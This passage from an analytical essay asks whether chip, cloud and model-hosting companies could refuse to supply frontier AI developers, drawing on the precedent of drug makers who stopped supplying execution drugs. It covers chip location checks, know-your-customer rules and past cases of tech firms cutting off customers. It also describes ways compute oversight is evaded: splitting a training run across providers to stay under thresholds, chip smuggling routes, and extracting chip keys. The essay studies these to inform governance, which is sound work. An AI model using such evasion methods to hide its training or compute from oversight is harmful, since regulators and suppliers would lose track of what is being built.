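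Cloud and chip companies also own shares in the developers they supply. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *RCP Channel Briefing* (2025). Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, and Huang confirmed that the company had invested in both. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic.

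For these companies the right-hand side of the inequality needs another term, V, for the fall in the value of their shares:

R + L + S > P + G + V

If Microsoft refused to supply OpenAI and this cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $13.5 billion on its OpenAI shares at the October 2025 valuation, as well as the cloud revenue. Drug makers had no comparable stake in executions.

Some of these investments were partly meant to win the customer. Huang said that Amazon and Google invested large sums in Anthropic early on so that it would use their compute. Nvidia could not do the same at the time, and he regrets not seeing how badly developers needed money from their suppliers. "I'm not going to make that same mistake again," he told Patel. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* mentions a $30 billion compute deal that Anthropic, Microsoft and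 Nvidia agreed in late 2025.

A large shareholder can sometimes influence a company without cutting it off. Microsoft might ask OpenAI for stricter safety testing, and OpenAI would have reason to listen. But Microsoft would be acting as an owner that wants the company to do well, which is quite different from what campaigners asked Lundbeck to do.

### Google supplies itself

Vertical integration means one company carries out several steps of a supply chain, as Google does with chips, cloud computing and frontier models. Patel observed that Google's own chips, called TPUs, already provide most of its compute.

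No independent chip designer or cloud company can therefore refuse Google the way Lundbeck refused Texas. Campaigners could ask Google's cloud division to stop serving Google's AI researchers, but both report to the same chief executive, so this would gain nothing over asking Google directly to stop training frontier models.

Google still needs another company to make its chips. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's AI chips, according to *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025). Campaigners looking for an independent supplier to pressure would have to go at least that far up the supply chain, to companies few people have heard of.

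Other companies are moving in the same direction. Amazon has its own AI chip, Trainium, and OpenAI is developing one while also buying from AMD. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts in 2025 that the company had to pay for its own "model capability" because this would set Microsoft apart in the long run. In November 2026 Nvidia, the leading chip designer, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

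Huang has said that Nvidia does not want to become a cloud company, because plenty of others will do that work. Nvidia has still financed several cloud companies. Huang told Patel that CoreWeave, one of the new companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would not exist without Nvidia's support. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and guaranteed up to $6.3 billion more. CoreWeave relies on Nvidia for its chips and some of its money, so campaigners who approached it separately would not be dealing with a fully independent compute provider.

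A company that sells computing power and also builds its own AI models could have a selfish motive to refuse a sale. Anthropic has agreed to use several gigawatts' worth of Google's TPUs, and its models compete with Google's. Google could hold back a rival by withholding the chips, though this would hurt its own investment in Anthropic. Withholding them would do little to limit frontier AI, since Google could use the same chips to train its next model.

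### What the product is for

Medicine has a settled rule against harming patients, and doctors, pharmacists and drug makers all know it. Companies such as Par could therefore treat an execution as a misuse of their drugs without taking a side on the death penalty.

Computing has no equivalent rule, because a chip has no single proper use. The same processor can predict the weather, design a drug or help someone break into a hospital's computers. Training frontier models is also one of the main uses for which Nvidia designs its best chips. If Nvidia refused to sell them for that purpose, it would have to say that a major, lawful use of its own product was too dangerous, which is a much bigger claim than saying it was protecting the product from misuse.

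Huang plainly does not believe it. Most of his argument with Patel was about China, where US export controls limit what Nvidia may sell. Patel brought up Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at finding software security flaws. He asked whether the US should stop selling chips to China if a Chinese company could use them to train a similar model. He compared AI chips to enriched uranium, which countries do not sell freely even though it has peaceful uses. Huang called the analogy "lousy" and said the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips or electricity.

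He also made a broader case for selling. He said China already has plenty of chips, energy and AI researchers, and trains good models with them. If American companies leave that market, he argued, Chinese developers will write their software for Huawei's chips, and countries that adopt Chinese open-weight models will buy Huawei's chips to run them. He blamed similar policies for the decline of the American telecommunications industry. He wanted Patel to acknowledge that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial".

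This is a serious argument about national advantage, and it does not depend on Nvidia's profits. But Patel pointed out that Huang was saying both that Nvidia's chips were much better than Huawei's and that China would do the same things without them. Huang replied that a buyer with no better choice takes the only one available. That explains why China buys from Huawei, but not why better chips would make no difference to what it can build.

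Nvidia's November forecast also shows that it can grow without the sales its chief executive, Huang, was defending in April. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter and assumes that none will come from selling data centre compute to China. Huang would surely argue harder for the customers who provide most of Nvidia's revenue today.

Huang has described a policy close to the opposite of an end-use restriction. He said Nvidia avoids picking winners among AI developers and tries to invest in all of them. American labs hear about its new chips first and get the first chance to buy them, and Nvidia may invest in labs that cannot afford them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no hint in the first half of the interview that Huang sees Nvidia as anything but an ordinary hardware business, though an unusually large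 and profitable one.

Other suppliers have objected to restrictions on similar grounds. Barry (2026) recalls in *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit* that Peter Wennink, who ran ASML for years, argued that if the Dutch government stopped the company from selling to China, the Chinese would build the machines themselves. Nadella said that each time Microsoft refused some business, "the day after, I feel better", but his reasons were commercial. He did not want the company to depend on customers who bought only one kind of service.

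Barry, who invests in defence technology, thinks Huang's position on China is defensible but that Huang evaded the question of what a seller owes his country. Barry contrasts him with Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, who in 1976 led a Pentagon task force on which American technologies would be dangerous in an adversary's hands. Congress wrote much of the task force's report into the export law of 1979. Barry's example suggests that the electronics industry once had a norm of being candid about dangerous uses. That norm is weaker than the one in medicine, because Bucy helped the government decide what to restrict, whereas Lundbeck restricted a sale that was legal.

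Companies that sell access to models come closer to the drug makers' view. OpenAI asked the Pentagon for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those Anthropic had asked for, although it accepted a contract that allows any lawful purpose and negotiated its limits as amendments. According to Barry, Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He adds that the company may have judged, correctly, that its reputation for refusing was worth more than the lost revenue because its other customers valued it. Either way, Anthropic gave up far more money than Lundbeck ever did to stop particular customers from using its product.

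### Where AI suppliers are more exposed

An AI campaign would be easier than Reprieve's in some ways, because it would have far fewer companies to persuade than the dozens of drug makers Reprieve dealt with. Muldoon and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for top-end AI chips and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the cloud capacity needed to train advanced models. They argue that these bottlenecks create openings for resistance as well as for regulation. In principle, a single refusal by ASML or TSMC could have more effect than refusals by twenty drug makers.

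The same concentration makes each refusal more expensive, because a company with few competitors can charge high prices. Nvidia's 75% margin is part of the reason P is so large. Rivals would also gladly take the business. AMD would like to become OpenAI's main supplier, whereas no large drug maker wanted to be the main supplier to prisons.

Some customers may be reluctant to press Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a commentary on the interview, says some people in the industry fear that Nvidia might retaliate against critics when it allocates scarce chips. Huang denies that Nvidia does this. Still, an AI company that favours tighter controls has a reason to keep quiet while it waits for an order.

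Microsoft, Amazon and Google have famous brands and sell to the public, so bad publicity could drive away customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Nvidia is less exposed because its sales outside data centres were $8.2 billion last quarter, about 7% of its revenue, and a consumer boycott could reach only part of that.

Employees may have more influence, because AI companies compete for a small number of skilled people. After OpenAI agreed to its Pentagon contract in February 2026, its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. OpenAI revised the deal within days. Some earlier staff campaigns ended with a technology company cutting off a customer altogether. But the OpenAI and Google staff objected to particular military uses and did not ask their employers to stop building or supplying frontier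 AI, which is the work many of them joined to do.

Huang, who wants Nvidia to sell more chips, lost his job in November 2026 in a personal scandal that raised questions about national security. Many current and former employees, along with investors, signed a petition to bring him back, and President Trump pressed the board to do it. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, the share price opened 33% higher. Nvidia's reported profit and earnings per share imply about 24 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $1 trillion to the company's value.

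Investors do react to changes in Nvidia's reputation. The shares were still about 30% below the record they had reached a month before. But the scandal threatened the company's leadership and its standing in Washington, and the shareholders who lost money wanted Nvidia to resume normal business. A Danish pension fund could ask Lundbeck to stop supplying prisons without expecting its shares to lose value, but a fund that asks Nvidia to stop supplying frontier developers is asking for much lower returns on its own investment.

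Some AI leaders say that their own technology might cause a catastrophe, and campaigners could quote them. The drug makers' chief executives never said this about their medicines. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supports export controls. Patel recalled him saying that selling chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. His warnings might persuade a chip maker to refuse China, but his own company is one of the suppliers' customers, so he is very unlikely to ask Nvidia to refuse to supply Anthropic.

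Nvidia has accepted part of the warning. Barry notes that it joined Project Glasswing, the coalition Anthropic formed to fix security flaws before other developers build models as capable as Mythos. When Patel described a Chinese company using Nvidia's chips to find flaws in American software first, Huang agreed that it would be bad and said, "let's not let it happen." But he still wanted to sell the chips, and the safeguard he proposed was for American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for.

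## What withholding chips, cloud computing or hosted models can and cannot stop

If a chip designer or cloud company refused to supply a frontier developer, the effect would depend on how much control the company kept over its product after the sale. A drug maker lost most of its control once a vial reached a wholesaler. AI suppliers vary much more, from a chip designer that has already shipped its chips to a model host that can close a customer's account in minutes.

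| Product | What the supplier can see | What it can cut off | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold chips | The buyer, and a chip's rough location if it answers location checks | Future deliveries | When the buyer next needs chips |
| Rented compute | How much compute each customer uses, and roughly for what kind of work | Access to the machines | Almost at once |
| Hosted model | Requests and answers, if the host checks them | Access to the model | Almost at once |
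| Published weights | Nothing after the download | Nothing | Never |

### Chips after the sale

Egan and Heim pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that the United States cannot take back an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it. The seller is in much the same position. Nvidia can turn down a developer's next order, but the chips already in the developer's data centres will go on working.

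Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. A developer that expected to grow that fast and was refused more chips could keep training models on those it had, but it would soon fall behind its rivals.

A buyer refused by one supplier might also get chips from someone else. American export controls are the biggest test so far of whether anyone can keep AI chips from a particular group of buyers, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.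 Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

In *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and two co-authors wrote that American chip firms are "unwilling or unable" to stop this. They contrasted the firms with large banks, which may employ thousands of people to check customers and transactions because the fines for failing are so high. TD Bank, for example, paid almost $2 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to the chip firms, since a bank can see a suspicious payment pass through its own accounts, whereas Nvidia may never learn that a chip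 has been resold.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would give the seller or a regulator some information about where a chip is after the sale. In the most popular design, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which proves its identity in its reply using a secret key stored inside it. The server times the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A 10-millisecond round trip, for example, puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can only slow the reply down, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one near a server in Kuala Lumpur. Satellite positioning would not work as a substitute, because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and are easy to fake.

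Using several servers together can narrow down the location, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this method relatively imprecise. The imprecision matters most near a border.

Verifying chips' locations would cost little for a company of Nvidia's size. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer also reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and Nvidia now takes in the higher amount roughly every 15 minutes.

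Nvidia has already built location-tracking software as an optional service, according to a Reuters report relayed by PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*. But in March 2026 its trade association described mandatory tracking as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored a bill to require location checks, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But because it already offers a working product, Nvidia would find it hard to argue that the basic method is impossible.

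It is less clear whether the method can withstand a determined smuggler. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, letting another device answer in its place. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware, and in small tests they matched up to 100% of chips correctly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that existing protections on Nvidia's H100 chips are probably too weak and that a secure version may need new chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy opposes the checks, arguing in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that they could give attackers a way in.

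*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that these checks could produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends following up suspicious results with physical inspections and making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. A similar arrangement could have helped drug makers keep track of their vials.

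Location checks would help a supplier keep its chips out of a country. They would do very little to keep chips from a frontier developer, because a check can confirm that a chip is in Texas but not whether it is forecasting the weather or training a model. The checks also don't switch chips off. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that neither the timing method nor the bill requires a "kill switch", which Nvidia opposes.

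Chip designers could also build restrictions into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would determine their own location and restrict their operation in forbidden places. Another proposal would put a secure processor beside the chip to enforce rules remotely. A reliable version would let a company enforce an end-use restriction years after the sale, but only on chips with the extra hardware.

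### Renting out compute

A cloud company keeps the chips and sells time on them, which Egan and Heim saw as the main advantage of controlling compute through the cloud. The provider already knows how much each customer uses and can reduce or end access at any stage.

In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI compute. Egan and Heim proposed that year that the government require know-your-customer checks, an idea Microsoft had already put forward. The checks would apply only to customers whose usage exceeded a threshold, measured in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. Providers could estimate this from the chip-hours they bill. They would confirm these customers' identities, keep records, watch for fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, which could then order the provider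 to deny access. Egan and Heim wanted officials to revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they expected it to push those customers towards other suppliers.

The following year, Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the job has used. It would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. A cloud company could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a rule against unsafe models.

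More recent proposals describe the procedure in more detail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes questions about the customer's ultimate owners, key staff and intended use of the compute. Under *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), providers would have to refuse any unverified customer above the threshold, and governments could use the same system to pause frontier training. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers report each customer's total compute twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency.

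Most of these checks are unnecessary for the best-known developers. Amazon, for example, already knows that Anthropic trains frontier models. The checks matter when a refused developer rents through a subsidiary or a middleman, much as Lundbeck's order form mattered for a hospital that might have passed its pentobarbital to a prison.

Whether these checks invade customers' privacy depends on what the provider looks at. Egan and Heim thought their scheme did not require sacrificing privacy, because providers already hold the usage figures. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which judged such checks incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. Egan and Heim have the better argument as long as the provider only counts operations, but the objection gains force if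 the provider has to verify what the customer is using them for.

A cloud provider can suspend a customer quickly, but that doesn't destroy the customer's work. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training. If a developer can still retrieve the latest copy, it can continue training on another company's machines and lose mainly the time it takes to move.

### Hosted models and published weights

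A company that hosts a model has closer control than one that supplies chips or cloud computing, because every request passes through its servers. It can block one request, close one account or withdraw the model from everyone. Lundbeck would have had this much control over its drug only if its own staff had given every injection.

Deciding whom to block is harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that checks on training cover a few large customers with long-running jobs, whereas a model host handles huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. Reading those requests also intrudes much more on privacy than measuring a training run does. A provider might instead look for unusually heavy use, such as by someone searching for software flaws, but according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, such use probably would not reliably stand out.

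The host's power also depends on nobody else having the model. Once a developer has published the weights, a website can take down its own copy, but the copies people have downloaded will keep working without sending any requests to the developer. *Beyond Training* cites a researcher, Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete.

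### Hiding a training run

The compute a provider supplies to a customer can be calculated with a formula that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* takes from Heim and colleagues:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny, might use chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, each chip would perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

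10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

On 30,000 chips, the run would take a little over 96 days. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws about a kilowatt, the run needs 30 megawatts continuously, about as much as 25,000 American homes use. Faster chips would reduce these numbers, but today's largest runs probably use well over 10²⁶ operations.

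The chips used to train frontier AI are harder to hide than execution drugs. Indiana's six vials of pentobarbital held less than a can of soft drink, so one person could carry them to the prison in a bag, and a secrecy law could hide the seller. Even under a secrecy law, 30,000 chips would be known to the company that rents them out, the staff who maintain them and the utility that powers them. However, states usually announce an execution date in advance, so campaigners know when to look for the drug, while a developer need not tell the public when it starts training.

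A developer might try to hide the scale of its training by splitting the example run evenly among ten cloud companies, each of which would see only 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that training distributed in this way is also harder to recognise. Power use would be a clue but not proof, because climate simulations and financial models also keep large computers busy for long periods. Providers would therefore have to compare their records, and do so more than twice a year, since the example run could begin and end between two reports.

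Smuggled chips could be missing from these records entirely. Grunewald says some illegal shipments contain 10,000 chips that go straight into a data centre, and three such shipments would be enough for the example run. At about $37,500 per chip, the price in the Russian case, the $3 billion that apparently went through Malaysia would have bought around 80,000 chips. A large training run is conspicuous to people nearby, but a supplier on another continent may still not find out about it.

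Secrecy hardly matters at present for the leading American developers, because their suppliers know what they do with the compute and willingly provide it. Being able to see a training run would become useful only after a supplier or a government had decided to stop one.

### Where else a developer could turn

A developer that lost one cloud company would presumably try the others first, but finding enough capacity would be difficult. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and no provider is likely to have that much capacity idle during a chip shortage. Refusal by one big provider could therefore slow a frontier developer for months even if every competitor wanted its business, whereas a prison refused by drug makers needed to find only one obscure seller. Smaller cloud customers could also switch providers much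 more easily than a frontier developer.

Developers that can afford their own data centres have a more lasting way around cloud restrictions. In 2023 Egan and Heim considered this impractical for most AI developers, but Heim and colleagues noted the next year that some leading AI firms already ran their own. A developer that owns its chips still needs new ones, along with electricity and repairs, but no cloud company can cut off its access to the chips it has. Cloud companies therefore have the most power over mid-sized developers and the least over the richest, which train the most capable models.

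When Transformer examined the question in 2025, Chinese chips could only partly replace American ones. Huawei was far behind in both quality and volume, though China reportedly hoped to triple its production of AI chips the following year. An American developer would also have political reasons not to buy Chinese chips. A developer in China, whom American suppliers may already have to refuse, would be much better off with a slower domestic chip than with none.

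A middleman can also resell access by opening an account in its own name and letting someone the supplier would have refused use the compute or the hosted model. This works like the grey market in execution drugs, except that the supplier can close the account when it finds out, whereas Naari could only ask for its thiopental back.

People who only want to use a capable model can most easily find a substitute, because they can download an open-weight one. Many of the best come from China, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. A user whom every American host refused could therefore still use AI, but might be about a year behind the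 frontier.

### How long a high price keeps users out

Refusals might raise prices in AI as they did for execution drugs, with refused users paying more to reach a model through a middleman or a less efficient host. But the underlying cost is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

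Suppose a refusal makes a certain level of performance 100 times too expensive for some user. If the cost divides by 13 every year, the user has to wait

log 100 ÷ log 13 ≈ 1.8 years

before the price comes within reach. A 30-fold mark-up like the one Indiana seems to have paid for its pentobarbital would last about 16 months. Execution drugs have had no comparable fall in price.

The estimate of 1.8 years is rough. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The wait would be about 1.1 years at the first rate and 3 years at the second. They also caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The estimate holds only if other companies keep developing cheaper models and selling them to this user, directly or indirectly. A refusal broad enough to stop that work would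 also slow the fall in price.

All this applies only to using a model of a fixed standard. A hospital or a criminal who wants today's level of performance can wait for it to become cheap. A frontier developer that waits 1.8 years can then afford to match what its competitors could do 1.8 years earlier, but they will have moved on by then. Withholding compute could therefore make a developer fall behind the frontier, even though it would only briefly keep ordinary users from today's best performance.

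### Six weeks without a training run

Anthropic recently postponed a single training run, although no supplier had refused it anything. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

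Lifland (2026) estimated the effect the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or one day for every two to three weeks the training run is held back. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

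The estimate is so low because it assumes that research and development continue while the big run is on hold. Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments, with help from the company's existing models, and use what they learn to improve the big run when it starts.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor but make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive.

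Measures that affect research directly cause longer delays in the same kind of forecasting model. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is longer partly because the wait applies to every new model and not just once. Gould and Bostock still call the delay modest, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland warns that such figures are very uncertain, and they depend heavily on how much of AI research the forecasters expect AI to do.

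A cloud company that refused only to host large training runs would put a developer in a similar position to Anthropic's that November, although a refusal with no end date would eventually set the developer back far more than a six-week pause. To slow research sooner, the provider would have to withhold compute for experiments and for the models that assist researchers. Lifland favours limits on the compute that companies devote to AI research, which would have roughly that effect. A cloud company would find it difficult to enforce such limits alone. It can probably distinguish training a model from running one, as Heim and colleagues say, but a model helping to design its successor may look much the same from outside as one answering a paying customer.

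## When technology suppliers have cut off customers

Technology companies have sometimes cut off customers without a government order. Google left a Pentagon project in 2018, and Amazon took the social network Parler off its cloud in 2021. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli military unit, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from its models. None of these cases involved a compute provider refusing a frontier developer, so they are only indirect evidence of whether one would, but they give some idea of why technology companies refuse customers and how much trouble the refusal causes.

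### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). At least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

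Google gave up little existing revenue, and its main loss was expected growth. Its executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Google did not give up military customers in general, since Greene's division was still bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions.

Because Google worked until the contract ended, the Pentagon had nine months to prepare. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after March 2019 and had a different company maintain them. Google's withdrawal had not stopped this work, but Apple did when it bought that company in an unrelated takeover in early 2020.

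Accounts differ on who replaced Google. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* names the data company Palantir, whose Maven contract had a ceiling of more than $1 billion by May 2025. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* questions whether Palantir did, because Amazon and Microsoft also kept working on Maven. Either way, the Pentagon had several willing suppliers.

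One member of the Maven team thought the protest had slowed the project. He blamed the delay for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, arguing that better AI would have prevented it. His claim is hard to check, and any delay was temporary. CSIS reports that in 2026 American forces used Maven's software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

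Google's change of policy outlasted its effect on Maven. After the protest, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge from its website in February 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported in May 2026 that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". When news of the deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed a letter against it, a number that later grew to about a thousand. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

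Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the second protest was weaker because layoffs had reduced the staff's bargaining power and companies now hoped that AI might replace some engineers. She said Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for employees to organise. One researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues did not know about the new contract because Google had never clearly told them.

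### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on Amazon's cloud. In November 2020 members of the public began complaining to Amazon about posts that encouraged violence. Amazon sent Parler 98 examples over the next several weeks and was unhappy with how few Parler removed. On 6 January 2021, rioters stormed the US Capitol, and some posted videos of themselves on Parler.

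BuzzFeed News reported that Amazon employees had publicly called for the company to drop Parler and that a petition had gathered thousands of signatures. On Saturday 9 January, Amazon told Parler it would suspend the service just before midnight on Sunday. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores the same weekend.

Parler's chief executive, John Matze, warned users that the site might be down for up to a week, but it was down for five weeks. Matze said that the announcements by Amazon, Apple and Google had led most of Parler's other vendors to leave as well (Vincent, 2021, *Parler goes offline after Amazon drops AWS support*). Firstpost (2021) reported that many large web hosts then turned Parler away.

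Parler needed only one company willing to host it, just as a prison looking for pentobarbital needs only one willing seller. SkySilk, a small hosting company near Los Angeles, eventually took Parler on. The site came back intermittently on 15 February, though Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). SkySilk's chief executive said he was defending "the right to private judgment".

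Parler sued, alleging that Amazon had acted for political reasons and to favour Twitter. On 21 January, federal judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service immediately, but the lawsuit could continue (Rosenblatt 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). Parler had won nothing in court by the time it found a new host.

Amazon lost little money by suspending Parler. Parler had been paying it more than $300,000 a month, and Amazon had millions of other cloud customers. Amazon also rarely cut off customers over content. Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021) states that the company acted over prohibited content in about 75 accounts in 2020 but had not terminated any customer for such content since 2017.

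By that count, Amazon did not terminate Parler either. It suspended only the services that made the site public, left the account open and preserved the data so that Parler could move it elsewhere. This helped Parler move, but the suspension still closed the social network in practice, because nobody could visit it. Amazon objected to one kind of post but could not remove those posts itself without taking down the whole site.

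Amazon told Congress that it had decided independently to drop Parler and had not been in contact with Apple or Google. But refusals can reinforce one another without coordination. Once three of the largest technology companies had publicly rejected Parler, smaller vendors had an obvious reason to avoid it, much as each drug maker's refusal put more pressure on those still selling.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

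Microsoft took longer to act. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Some employees campaigned against the contracts under the name No Azure for Apartheid, which refers to Microsoft's cloud service. In May the company said an internal review had found "no evidence" that the military had used Azure to target or harm people.

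On 6 August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a second review nine days later and hired an outside law firm. Workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters that month, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Protesters also got into company president Brad Smith's office.

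In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft was a company, not "a government or a country", and that it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its standard terms already prohibited that use, so Microsoft presented the decision as enforcing a contract.

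The investigators worked from financial records, internal documents and staff messages without opening any of the customer's files, because Microsoft also promises its customers privacy. These records showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft could see how much storage the ministry used, but it could not find out for itself what the recordings were. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had that information.

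The same reporting alerted the customer, Unit 8200, which appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries the Guardian's report. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

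The unit had therefore probably left about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. A commentary in Lawfare treated the episode as proof that private companies, as well as governments, can use "kill switches" on state surveillance. Microsoft did have such a switch, but seems to have used it only after the unit had emptied its account.

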